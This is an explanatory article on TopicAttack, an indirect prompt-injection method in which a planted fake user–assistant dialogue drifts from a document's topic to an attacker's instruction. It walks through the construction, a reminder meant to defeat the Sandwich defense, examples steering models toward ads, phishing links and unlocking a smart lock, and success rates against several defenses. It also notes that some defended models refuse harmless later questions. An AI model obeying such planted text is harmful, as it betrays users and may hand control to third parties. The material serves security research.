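# TopicAttack: Indirect Prompt Injection through Gradual Topic Transitions

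## What TopicAttack is and how it is built

TopicAttack is an attack on applications built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker plants an instruction in a document that the model will read while working for someone else. Before the instruction, the attacker adds an invented conversation that gradually moves from the document's topic to the attacker's. Yulin Chen, Haoran Li, Yuexin Li, Yue Liu, Yangqiu Song and Bryan Hooi, of the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, developed the method. Chen posted the first version of their paper on 18 July 2025 and a revision on 4 October, and the team published it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing, in Suzhou, China. In *TopicAttack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report success rates above 90 percent in most of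 their tests.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An application of this kind usually gives the model an instruction, such as "summarize this" or "answer this question", and some material to work on, such as a web page, an email or a résumé. People easily tell the two apart, but a language model has no built-in way to do so, as David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from material.

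Developers have tried to mark the boundary themselves, for instance by putting quotation marks or other delimiters around the material. In *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) showed that this is weak because the whole input, delimiters included, reaches the model as a single list of integers, and an attacker can write text that makes another continuation more likely than the one the developer wanted. Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by making the database engine treat the typed text only as data. David C doubts that a similar fix will ever exist for language models.

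In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in outside content that a model later reads while serving a user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Unlike in a direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the model, the attacker is a third party who controls only a resource that the model will read. The victim is often the user, according to a classification of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

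### Five older attacks

Chen and colleagues compared TopicAttack with five earlier attacks. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) had already described these five in a common form, in which the document comes first, the injected instruction comes last, and each attack puts something different between the two.

- Naive puts nothing there, so the injected instruction simply follows the document's last sentence.
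- Escape inserts special characters, such as a run of line breaks, to set the instruction apart from the text above it.
- Ignore inserts a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- Fake completion inserts an invented answer, so that the user's request seems finished, and then gives a new instruction.
- Combined uses the line breaks, the invented answer and the sentence telling the model to disregard what came before, all in one injection.

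TopicAttack builds on fake completion. Willison demonstrated fake completion with a harmless example in which a model had to summarize a short text about owls. The text ended with an already written one-line summary, followed by a request for a poem about a panda, and the model wrote the poem.

Liu and colleagues compared the five attacks on GPT-4, over 49 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task, and scored how well the model performed the attacker's task on a scale from 0 to 1. Even Naive, the crudest attack, worked rather well on this undefended 2023 model, averaging 0.62. Fake completion averaged 0.70, and Combined scored highest. Researchers still use these attacks to test defenses. *BASIS*, a defense paper from August 2026, includes Naive, Escape, fake completion and Combined among its six fixed attack types.

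Chen and colleagues thought the five attacks shared a weakness, which is that they change the subject abruptly. For example, the document is about a city, and the next sentence demands an advertisement for coffee. According to them, the model often keeps to the user's question after such a change, especially when its developers have trained it to resist injections. Fake completion and Combined supply a pretext for a new request, but the request is still unrelated to the text before it. TopicAttack adds text that gradually leads from the document's topic to the injected request.

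### What the attacker knows

The threat model assumes an attacker with limited access and knowledge. The attacker can read and then edit outside content, such as a web page that a search tool may return, but cannot alter the model or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The attacker also does not know which model the application runs, what the system prompt contains, what the user asks, or which defense, if any, is in place.

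The attacker also does not know the real role markers, which are labels that mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. A chat application wraps each turn in these labels before passing it to the model, and their exact form varies between developers. Chen and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the attacker knows none of these details, since most developers do not publish them. This assumption also rules out gradient-based attacks, which use the model's parameters to calculate a string of characters that will push the model toward a chosen output.

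TopicAttack as published constructs an injection from only the document and the instruction that the attacker wants to plant, without testing drafts on a chatbot. A real attacker might know more, since anyone can test drafts on a public chatbot. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works.

An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the reply contains specific content the attacker wants, such as an advertisement or a link to a phishing site. An attack on an agent, a model that can use tools, succeeds if the agent uses the tool the attacker wants. The paper's example is an injected instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, which succeeds if the agent calls the function that grants access.

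TopicAttack depends on smooth transitions, but the attacker doesn't know the user's question and so can't tell where the conversation should start. Chen and colleagues use the document's topic instead, which the attacker does know. It is probably close to the question's topic, because the application fetched the document for its relevance to the question. If a search tool returns a passage about the area of Jacksonville, the user very likely asked something about Jacksonville. This substitution should be safest for short passages on one subject. A wrong guess is more likely with a long page on many subjects or an inbox that an agent reads from top to bottom.

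### The construction

The paper's notation is short. I_ori is the original instruction, what the user asked the model to do. T_b is the benign document and I_inj the injected instruction. The attacker turns these last two into a poisoned document, T_inj:

T_inj = T_b ⊕ T_t ⊕ I_inj

The sign ⊕ means joining texts end to end. T_t is the transition conversation, an invented dialogue between a user and an assistant:

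T_t = [a_0, u_1, a_1, ..., u_m, a_m]

Each u is an invented user turn, and each a is an invented assistant turn. TopicAttack sets m to 5, so there are five exchanges, preceded by one additional assistant turn.

That extra turn, a_0, is a bare acknowledgment placed straight after the document. It serves the same purpose as the invented summary in Willison's owl example, because it looks like an assistant's reply to the user's question and the document. If the model treats that reply as genuine, the original instruction appears complete and whatever follows appears to be a new request.

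The five exchanges gradually shift the topic from the document, T_b, to the injected instruction, I_inj. Chen and colleagues say the topic of the first exchange, u_1 and a_1, should be close to that of T_b, and the topic of the last, u_m and a_m, should be close to that of I_inj, but they don't quantify "close". They generate the dialogue with an auxiliary model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is faster than writing one by hand for every new document. They give the model the document, the number of exchanges and the target topic, and ask for a conversation that moves gradually from the document's topic to the target. In this conversation, the invented user asks questions and supplies accompanying pieces of text, and the invented assistant answers.

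Since the real role markers are unknown, the attacker makes some up. TopicAttack uses plain words in square brackets to show who is speaking, with further labels for instructions, data and responses. A model may not treat these invented labels as real, but there was earlier evidence that models often do. In *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, Chen and Yao (2024) attacked GPT-4o and other models with invented conversations. They observed that a model cannot check whether a turn labeled as its own reply really came from it. Most versions of their attack copied the target's actual markers. One used ordinary words for "user" and "assistant" instead, for cases where the markers are unknown or a filter removes them, and they expected it to succeed less often. Their conversations went directly from one invented answer to the attacker's demand, and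 TopicAttack adds a gradual change of subject between the two.

The injected instruction, I_inj, comes after the last exchange, under a label that presents it as the user's next turn. The earlier exchanges have already introduced its subject.

The injected text ends with a reminder, which the formula leaves out. It is an instruction to disregard any later instructions, followed by a label suggesting that everything after it is only data. The reminder is meant to counter Sandwich, a defense some developers use, in which the user's original instruction is repeated after the outside content so that the model reads the legitimate request last.

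The application may then apply a defense, written Def, and the model M produces its response:

R = M(Def(I_ori, T_inj))

For a chatbot, the attack counts as successful if the answer to the injected instruction appears anywhere in R, even if the model also answers the user's question.

The only change for agents is that the auxiliary model writes a conversation in which the assistant gradually receives permission to carry out the attacker's action. In the smart-lock example, the conversation would have to reach the subject of locks and also make it seem, by the end, that the invented user has authorized the assistant to let the stranger in.

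Gradual approaches to a forbidden request predate TopicAttack. NIST describes Crescendo, an attack in which a user leads a chatbot through a series of innocent-looking messages toward something it would refuse if asked outright. The chatbot answers each message, and the attacker adjusts the next one. TopicAttack instead delivers, in one block of text, a whole conversation that the target model took no part in.

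### From Jacksonville to Starbucks

The paper's main example is harmless. A user asks a chatbot for the land area of Jacksonville, and the application retrieves a passage that gives the city's total area as 874.3 square miles, according to the Census Bureau. Someone has tampered with the passage by injecting an instruction to write an engaging advertisement for Starbucks coffee.

In an abrupt attack, that request would directly follow the census figures, and the model might well ignore it and report the area. TopicAttack puts the invented acknowledgment there instead. The invented user then asks how big Jacksonville is, which is nearly what the real user asked, and the invented assistant replies with something about the city's size. The subject shifts over the next exchanges until the invented user asks whether Jacksonville has any Starbucks branches and the assistant confirms that it has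 several. The request for the advertisement comes next, followed by the reminder. Because the last exchange was already about Starbucks, a request to write about the brand is no longer abrupt. If the attack works, the real user gets a Starbucks promotion instead of the area.

Two other examples in the paper move from the small streams around the Rhine to a web address that stands in for a phishing link, and from the early history of Warsaw to praise for Donald Trump's record on healthcare. The Warsaw transition is less smooth than the Jacksonville one, because the invented user has to ask an odd question about how Warsaw's history compares with modern political figures. Some pairs of topics have no natural connection, so the auxiliary model has to force one.

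"Smooth" describes the text as a model processes it. But a person who opened the tampered Jacksonville page would see a paragraph of geography followed by a chat transcript with bracketed labels and unidentified speakers, ending in a demand for an advertisement. The injected text is also easier to notice because it is far longer than older injections, which can fit in a line or two.

An attacker can hide the injected text from people, though. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat could follow instructions that were invisible to the user on a web page open in the user's browser. Liu and colleagues mention white letters on a white background, which a human reader can't see but software still extracts from a PDF. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler has since found real websites hiding injected text meant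 to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Software can still read text hidden from people, so a filter could search incoming documents for bracketed role labels, but attackers make up these labels and can easily replace them. For much the same reason, David C warns against defenses that block known phrases, since attackers can always find another wording.

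## The authors' tests on chatbots and agents

Yulin Chen and colleagues tested TopicAttack and the five older attacks on ten models, in chatbots and agents. The chatbots answered a question using a document that contained an injection, and the agents read a tool result that contained one. Three of the models, Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, are small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four are larger open models with 70 to 405 billion parameters, and the other three are OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All ten date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since superseded them.

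### The test cases

The chatbot cases come from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team. Chen, Li and colleagues took questions and supporting passages from two public datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and paired each with an injected instruction to create Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA, with 900 cases each. They used GPT-4o to write the instructions, which serve phishing, advertising or propaganda and are the same in both sets.

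The agent cases come from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 17 user requests. Each request calls for a tool that fetches text outsiders can edit, such as patients' reviews of a doctor. The benchmark runs no tools. It assumes the agent has made the right first call and gives it a prepared result, with the injection in the part an outsider could have written.

Yulin Chen and colleagues used only the benchmark's "Direct Harm" cases, in which a single tool call is enough to hurt the user, for example by unlocking the front door or transferring money. Combining the 30 harmful instructions with the 17 requests gives 510 cases. They left out the data-stealing cases, in which the agent has to retrieve private data and then send it to the attacker. The results therefore show how often an agent takes one harmful step, but provide little evidence about longer attacks.

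### What counts as a success

Every injected instruction in the chatbot datasets has a "probe", a short piece of text such as a web address, and an automatic check searches the reply for it. Earlier benchmarks mostly injected simple questions. Chen and colleagues moved away from these partly because a model can word a correct answer in ways that an automatic check misses. In the agent tests, an attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

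Neither rule measures whether the model also did what the user asked. The probe check can also count a harmless reply as a success, such as one that repeats a phishing address to warn the user about it.

### The four defenses

Two of the defenses, Sandwich and Spotlighting, change only the text that the application sends to the model. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, require training the model further. Yulin Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train the largest models, so they tested these two only on the three small ones.

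**Sandwich.** This defense, described in Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense*, places the outside content between two prompts. The second prompt repeats the user's instruction, and TopicAttack's reminder is meant to counter this repetition.

**Spotlighting.** Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft proposed three versions of this defense in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The version used against TopicAttack puts a special character, such as a caret, between the words of the document. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to take instructions from marked text. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized documents, this reduced the attack success rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent, but that test used only simple injections that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a keyword. For the most capable models, Hines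 and colleagues recommended a stronger version that encodes the whole document, for example in base64. The TopicAttack tests don't include that version.

Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers inserted by a defense similar to Spotlighting work mainly by changing how the model splits an injection's trigger phrases into tokens. Spotlighting might therefore do badly against TopicAttack, which relies on a whole conversation and may depend less on any one phrase.

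In *StruQ*, Sizhe Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separated the instruction from the document with reserved tokens and filtered out any imitations of those tokens from the document. They then fine-tuned a model on examples of which about half were ordinary, a quarter had a Naive injection in the document, and a quarter had a fake completion. The correct answer always responded to the original instruction and ignored any injected one. In their own tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2 percent of the time.

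**SecAlign.** StruQ shows the model only good answers. Sizhe Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also showed it the bad answer it should avoid. Each training example has an input x that contains an injection, a desirable answer y_w to the original instruction, and an undesirable answer y_l to the injected one. Training minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

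Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, 0.1. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, and when the bad answer becomes less likely. StruQ's loss, −log p(y_w|x), contains only the good answer. A model can produce so many different texts that making one more likely may barely lower the probability of another.

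SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0 percent on all five models its developers tried. On InjecAgent, it reduced the attack success rate against Llama3-8B from 75.9 percent to 0. The developers warned that attacks they had not tested, such as injections through multi-turn conversations, might still get through.

### Where TopicAttack gains most

TopicAttack had the highest success rate in 67 of the 72 combinations of model, test set and defense in the main experiments. Its lead varies widely, as this selection shows. The chatbot rows are from Inj-SQuAD, and all figures are percentages.

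| Model and use | Defense | TopicAttack | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, chatbot | SecAlign | 90.67 | 4.22 (Ignore) |
| Llama3-8B, chatbot | SecAlign | 0.44 | 0.22 (Ignore) |
| Llama3-8B, chatbot | StruQ | 98.67 | 16.67 (Combined) |
| GPT-4o, chatbot | Spotlighting | 99.56 | 28.33 (fake completion) |
| GPT-4o, chatbot | Sandwich | 60.44 | 9.78 (fake completion) |
| GPT-4o-mini, agent | None | 97.06 | 87.65 (Ignore) |
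| GPT-4.1, agent | None | 78.63 | 55.69 (fake completion) |
| Llama3.1-70B, agent | None | 99.02 | 99.41 (Combined) |

Undefended chatbots were often easy to attack even without TopicAttack. On undefended GPT-4o, Combined succeeded in 96.00 percent of cases and TopicAttack in 100. The gap widened when the application had a defense. With Spotlighting, Combined succeeded in 22.67 percent of cases and TopicAttack in 99.56. With Sandwich, the rates were 9.00 and 60.44 percent. On undefended Llama3-8B, TopicAttack succeeded in 87.89 percent of cases and Combined in 86.67, a difference of 11 cases out of 900, which is too small to show a real advantage.

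Yulin Chen and colleagues summarize their results as a success rate of over 90 percent "in most cases". That is correct, since 46 of the 72 TopicAttack results, or 64 percent, are above 90. But they are unevenly spread:

- 17 of 20 with no defense
- 15 of 20 with Spotlighting
- 6 of 6 with StruQ
- 4 of 6 with SecAlign
- 4 of 20 with Sandwich

Sandwich is therefore the main exception to the headline claim, though its record elsewhere is mixed. In the StruQ paper, Sizhe Chen and colleagues found that repeating the instruction cut the success rate of their strongest handwritten attack from 96 to 39 percent on Llama-7B. In the SecAlign paper, it didn't help Llama3-8B at all. It seems to do little harm to answer quality, since Llama3-8B's accuracy on ordinary questions was 78.77 percent with Sandwich and 77.77 without it in the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues. Against TopicAttack, Sandwich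 worked better than Spotlighting on nearly every model, but the attack's success rate still ranged from 47.44 percent on the Qwen2-72B chatbot to 99.00 percent on the GPT-4o-mini chatbot. Some replies counted as successes may answer the repeated question and also contain the attacker's text, but the scoring doesn't separate these cases.

### Agents

The large open models were so vulnerable as agents that TopicAttack had little room to improve on older attacks. With no defense, even the Naive attack succeeded in 84 to 98 percent of cases, and on three of the four models at least one older attack did slightly better than TopicAttack. TopicAttack helped mainly against the Sandwich defense, where it beat the best older attack by 32 percentage points on Llama3-70B and 16 on Qwen2-72B, but by less than 4 on the other two models. Against the Spotlighting defense on Llama3.1-70B, it succeeded in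 90.78 percent of cases, compared with 96.86 percent for the older Ignore attack.

The closed models were harder to attack, but TopicAttack had the highest success rate in all nine tests on them. Without a defense, it led the best older attack by 9 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, 15 on GPT-4o and 23 on GPT-4.1. Its success rate passed 90 percent in only three of the nine tests, all on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 was the most resistant agent, with an attack success rate of 78.63 percent, although TopicAttack succeeded against it in all 900 undefended chatbot cases.

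These rates depend on much more than the attack, so comparing attacks within one set of tests is more informative than any single rate. When Zhan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, plain direct-harm injections succeeded 14.7 percent of the time on a GPT-4 agent whose prompt told it not to use tools in harmful ways. Naive, which is essentially the same plain injection, reached 66.27 percent on GPT-4o in the TopicAttack tests.

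### Two odd results from the retrained models

SecAlign almost completely stopped TopicAttack on Llama3-8B, where the attack succeeded in 0.44 percent of Inj-SQuAD cases and 0.78 percent of Inj-TriviaQA cases. SecAlign failed on the other two small models, where TopicAttack succeeded between 90.67 and 94.56 percent of the time. No older attack succeeded more than 1.56 percent of the time on Qwen2-7B with SecAlign, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have thought the model safe.

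Yulin Chen and colleagues don't explain why the models differ. The training settings may be the reason. SecAlign's developers tuned the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model) separately for each of their five models, including Llama3-8B but not Qwen2-7B or Llama3.1-8B. Alternatively, retraining may have made Llama3-8B less useful in general. A model that follows neither the user nor the attacker gets an excellent security score, and Sizhe Chen and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Llama3-8B with StruQ and tried it on a different benchmark. The TopicAttack results don't include a test of how well the retrained models still did ordinary tasks.

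StruQ made Llama3-8B more vulnerable to TopicAttack. On the 900 cases of Inj-SQuAD, the attack succeeded 98.67 percent of the time with StruQ and 87.89 percent with no defense. On Inj-TriviaQA, the rates were 99.22 and 91.67 percent. StruQ's training did work against abrupt attacks, reducing the Naive attack's success rate on Inj-SQuAD from 53.56 percent to 3.33. It may have taught the model to ignore an unrelated request at the end of a document without teaching it not to follow any request in a document. That would explain why StruQ didn't help against TopicAttack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

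The team trained both defenses with only the Naive attack as the adversarial example, which limits what these results can show. Both published recipes also include fake completions, which make up about a quarter of StruQ's training examples and a tenth of SecAlign's. The omission matters because TopicAttack is an extended fake completion. In StruQ's tests on Llama-7B, the best of six handwritten attacks succeeded 16 percent of the time after training with Naive alone, and adding fake completions reduced that to 0. Chen and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper that StruQ trained only on Naive generalizes poorly to fake completion. The TopicAttack results confirm this, as ordinary fake completion succeeded 78.56 percent of the time against their StruQ version of Qwen2-7B.

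The tests show that training a model on abrupt injections alone doesn't protect it from TopicAttack, but not that StruQ or SecAlign would fail if trained as their developers intended. The closest evidence in the developers' own work is an experiment on Llama3-8B, in which they put several invented exchanges before the attacker's demand, each showing an assistant obeying an injection. The attack never succeeded against either the StruQ or the SecAlign model, but those exchanges did not lead gradually from the document's topic to the demand.

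### An earlier conversation and a different position

In the main tests, the user's question was the first message, and the injection came at the end of the document. Yulin Chen and colleagues varied both conditions on Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, using Inj-SQuAD.

To imitate a longer chat, the authors had GPT-4o write four questions and answers about the document and put them in the chat history before the user's final question. The injected document arrived only with that last question. TopicAttack's success rate on GPT-4.1 was 99.00 percent without a defense and 94.89 percent with Spotlighting. With Sandwich, it fell from 61.89 percent in the single-question test to 34.44 percent, the lowest for any model other than the SecAlign version of Llama3-8B. The best older attack reached 10.67 percent in the same test. Real users often ask several questions in a row, so 34.44 percent is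 probably a better estimate of TopicAttack's success rate than the single-question figure for a chatbot that uses Sandwich.

When the team put the injection at a random point in the document, the older attacks generally became much weaker. On undefended Llama3.1-8B, Naive's success rate fell from 64.44 percent to 16.11, while TopicAttack's stayed at about 97. On GPT-4.1, TopicAttack succeeded 99.44 percent of the time with no defense and 40.44 percent with the Sandwich defense. Combined was an exception under Sandwich, rising from 16.22 percent at the end of the document to 30.33 at a random point, so TopicAttack's lead shrank to 10 points.

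### Comparison with gradient-based attacks

The team also compared TopicAttack with two gradient-based attacks, although the threat model rules out such attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a string to the injection and improves that string over many rounds, and the result usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN aims for readable text.

TopicAttack had a higher success rate than GCG or AutoDAN in nine of ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. On Llama3-8B with the Sandwich defense, it succeeded in 79.78 percent of cases, against 24.89 for AutoDAN and 20.00 for GCG. The exception was undefended Llama3-8B, where GCG succeeded in 96.11 percent of cases and TopicAttack in 87.89, although Yulin Chen and colleagues write that TopicAttack beat both methods in every setting.

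The comparison probably overstates StruQ's resistance to GCG. GCG succeeded only 3.78 percent of the time against the team's StruQ version of Llama3-8B, but Sizhe Chen and colleagues reported 58 percent against their own, more fully trained StruQ version of Llama-7B. The models and injected tasks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that GCG was weaker in the TopicAttack tests than it could have been. One possible reason is that the team optimized the strings on the undefended model and then reused them on the defended one, whereas an attacker with full access to a defended model could optimize against it directly.

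## Why it works: ablations and measurements inside the model

Chen and colleagues think TopicAttack works because the invented conversation makes the injected instruction less surprising. The text is already about the same subject when the model reaches the instruction, so the model attends more to it and less to the user's request. Their evidence comes from ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes) and from two measurements inside the models.

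### Adding one part at a time

TopicAttack builds on the fake completion attack by adding a transition conversation and a reminder, and by changing the role markers. Chen and colleagues tested fake completion with TopicAttack's markers, and they also tested TopicAttack without the reminder. Comparing these results with the main ones shows what each part adds. The figures are attack success rates on Inj-SQuAD, in percent.

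| Model and defense | Fake completion, original markers | Fake completion, TopicAttack's markers | Conversation added | Reminder added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, SecAlign | 1.89 | 3.56 | 59.89 | 90.67 |
| Qwen2-7B, SecAlign | 0.44 | 0.89 | 73.00 | 92.00 |
| Llama3-8B, StruQ | 3.33 | 5.22 | 98.22 | 98.67 |
| Qwen2-7B, StruQ | 78.56 | 96.22 | 97.89 | 99.22 |
| Llama3.1-8B, Sandwich | 30.89 | 10.44 | 54.11 | 79.67 |
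| Qwen2-7B, Sandwich | 52.67 | 56.89 | 46.56 | 68.56 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 84.67 | 55.44 | 88.22 | 87.89 |
| Qwen2-7B, none | 96.78 | 97.33 | 98.00 | 99.22 |

The conversation contributes most against the retrained models. On Llama3-8B with StruQ, it accounts for 93 percentage points and the reminder for less than one. Against SecAlign, the conversation also makes the largest difference on Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, but the reminder adds another 19 and 31 points. (Llama3-8B with SecAlign resists every version.)

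Across both datasets, adding the conversation raised the success rate in 25 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in four, all on Qwen2-7B with Sandwich or Spotlighting. With Sandwich on Inj-SQuAD, the rate fell 10 points, and TopicAttack beat fake completion only because of the reminder. Under the paper's explanation, a smoother lead-in should have helped, so these drops count against it, at least for this model.

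The conversation also matters much less when there is no defense. Fake completion already succeeded about 97 percent of the time on undefended Qwen2-7B, which left little to gain. On undefended Llama3-8B, most of the 33-point gain from the conversation only offsets the loss from switching to the new markers, which worked badly on that model. Fake completion with its original markers had reached 84.67 percent.

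### The reminder

The reminder is meant to counter the Sandwich defense, and it raised the success rate against that defense by 22 to 41 points in all six tests (three models on two datasets). Without a defense, it changed the rate by less than 3 points either way and lowered it in three of the six tests. With Spotlighting, it lowered the rate in four of six, by up to 5.66 points. These results don't match Chen and colleagues' claim that the reminder improves the success rate consistently.

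The reminder's effect against SecAlign is harder to explain, because no repeated instruction follows the document in those tests. The reminder describes the injected instruction as the only one the model needs to follow, which may make the model more likely to follow it even when no other instruction comes later. The reminder may also help by moving the injected instruction away from the very end of the document, where the training examples always put it. But position alone doesn't seem to help an attacker. Moving the Naive injection to a random point in the document lowered its success rate on Llama3.1-8B with SecAlign from 2.78 percent to 0.67 percent.

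### Are the new role markers responsible?

Chen and colleagues conclude that TopicAttack's role markers are not the main reason it beats fake completion. The older attack used labels beginning with hash signs, taken from the StruQ paper, while TopicAttack uses words in square brackets. In the fake completion test in the table, changing only the markers raised the success rate in 16 of 30 comparisons, lowered it in 12 and left it the same in two.

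Most of the results support attributing TopicAttack's lead over fake completion to the smooth transition rather than the new markers. Against SecAlign, fake completion succeeded at most 10.56 percent of the time with either set of markers. On Llama3-8B without a defense, the new markers lowered its success rate by 29 points. But on Qwen2-7B with StruQ, the new markers alone raised its success rate from 78.56 to 96.22 percent. That increase is about 85 percent of TopicAttack's total lead in that setting, so most of the lead there is not evidence for smooth transitions.

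The test also covers only a single use of the markers. A fake completion contains one invented assistant turn followed by one user turn, while TopicAttack has six of each, counting the opening acknowledgment and the injected instruction. Repeating the markers might strengthen their effect, even if they do little when used once.

### The missing comparison

The conversation lengthens the injection and repeats the markers, as well as making the topic change gradually. Chen and colleagues credit the gradual change, but they report no test with an equally long conversation that changes topic abruptly. They also fix the number of exchanges at five, so their results don't show whether one exchange would be enough or ten would be better.

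In the Jacksonville example, a suitable control would have five exchanges about Jacksonville, with the same markers, and then a sudden request for a Starbucks advertisement. If that worked as well as TopicAttack, the gradual transition would be unnecessary. The StruQ and SecAlign developers ran a test with several invented exchanges, but it can't serve as this control because they had also trained their models on fake completions.

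The invented conversation may also work as a demonstration for the model to copy. In the paper's phishing example, the invented user's last question includes the attacker's web address, and the invented assistant recommends visiting it. The injected instruction then asks for the same address. A model that continues the pattern would comply, whether the earlier exchanges changed topic smoothly or abruptly.

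A rival explanation is that the model mistakes the injected text for the user's own words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models identify who is speaking. They put identical web text inside different role tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recognize the role from the model's internal state. They then put text written like a user's message inside tags for tool output. The probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, that it was user text, which shows that the writing style had more influence than the tag.

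Ye and colleagues then wrapped one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in 212 different templates. Some templates stated that the next text came from the user, and others used chat labels borrowed from other models. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores for user text and 70 percent of the time in the group with the highest.

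They didn't test TopicAttack, but their account fits it well. Five labeled exchanges look much like a real chat, and the injected instruction looks like the user's next message. On this view, a long conversation could work even if it changed topic abruptly. The account would also have to explain why fake completion, which also presents its instruction as a user's message, does so badly against SecAlign. Perhaps its one short exchange looks less like a real chat.

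### What the defended models learned

The conversation's largest gains were against StruQ and SecAlign, which train the model to resist injections. Ideally, this training would teach the model to follow instructions from the user and ignore those in a document, but the model could learn something easier, such as what a typical injection looks like.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found signs that fine-tuning can teach a model something easier than distinguishing roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to put the developer's instructions above the user's, then added a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints. A model that distinguished roles should respond differently depending on whether the developer or the user wrote that sentence. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 percent of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 percent when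 it was in the developer's. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100 and 74 percent, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who wrote the sentence.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign by giving models two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recording how often the models refused to answer each. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a Llama-3 model with StruQ refused 6 percent of the questions placed first and 90 percent of those placed second. With SecAlign, the rates were 3.5 and 34 percent. The original model refused at most 4 percent in either position.

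Li and colleagues attribute this to position: the defended models have learned not to respond to whatever comes later in the prompt. But the two questions were chosen independently, so the second was also an abrupt change of subject, which would lead to the same refusals under Chen and colleagues' explanation. In a further test with five questions in a row, a Mistral model with StruQ responded less and less often as the prompt went on. That fits position better, since each change of subject was about as abrupt as the last. However, position can't be the full explanation, because TopicAttack's instruction also comes late and StruQ models follow it almost every time.

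The training data makes shortcuts like these likely. *LocalAlign* (2026), which proposes another defense, criticizes StruQ and a later version of SecAlign for relying on injections made from templates or designed by hand. The models in the TopicAttack tests had even narrower training, since the team used only the Naive attack. But unfamiliarity alone isn't enough for an injection to succeed, since fake completion was also missing from their training and almost always failed against SecAlign.

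### Surprise and attention

Chen and colleagues also looked for their explanation inside the models. To measure surprise, they calculated the average log perplexity of the injected instruction, given everything before it in the input. For an instruction of n tokens, x_1 to x_n, the standard definition is:

average log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(x_i | all earlier text)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Lower values mean the instruction was more predictable to the model.

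The paper's plot shows that TopicAttack lowers the perplexity of the injected instruction, and the paper suggests that this may contribute to the attack's success. But the last invented exchange before the instruction contains keywords from it, such as "Starbucks". Repeating a word usually makes it more predictable, so a conversation that changed topic abruptly but mentioned Starbucks might lower the perplexity too.

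The other measurement concerns attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention score, which sets how much information it takes from there. Chen and colleagues averaged these scores over the injected instruction and over the original one, and then divided:

attention ratio = average attention on I_inj ÷ average attention on I_ori

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tokens of the user's question receive an average attention score of 0.005 and those of the injected instruction 0.015, a ratio of 3. If a long conversation draws attention away from the user's question and lowers its average to 0.003, the ratio rises to 5, even though the injected instruction still averages 0.015. A high ratio could therefore result simply from the amount of text that TopicAttack adds.

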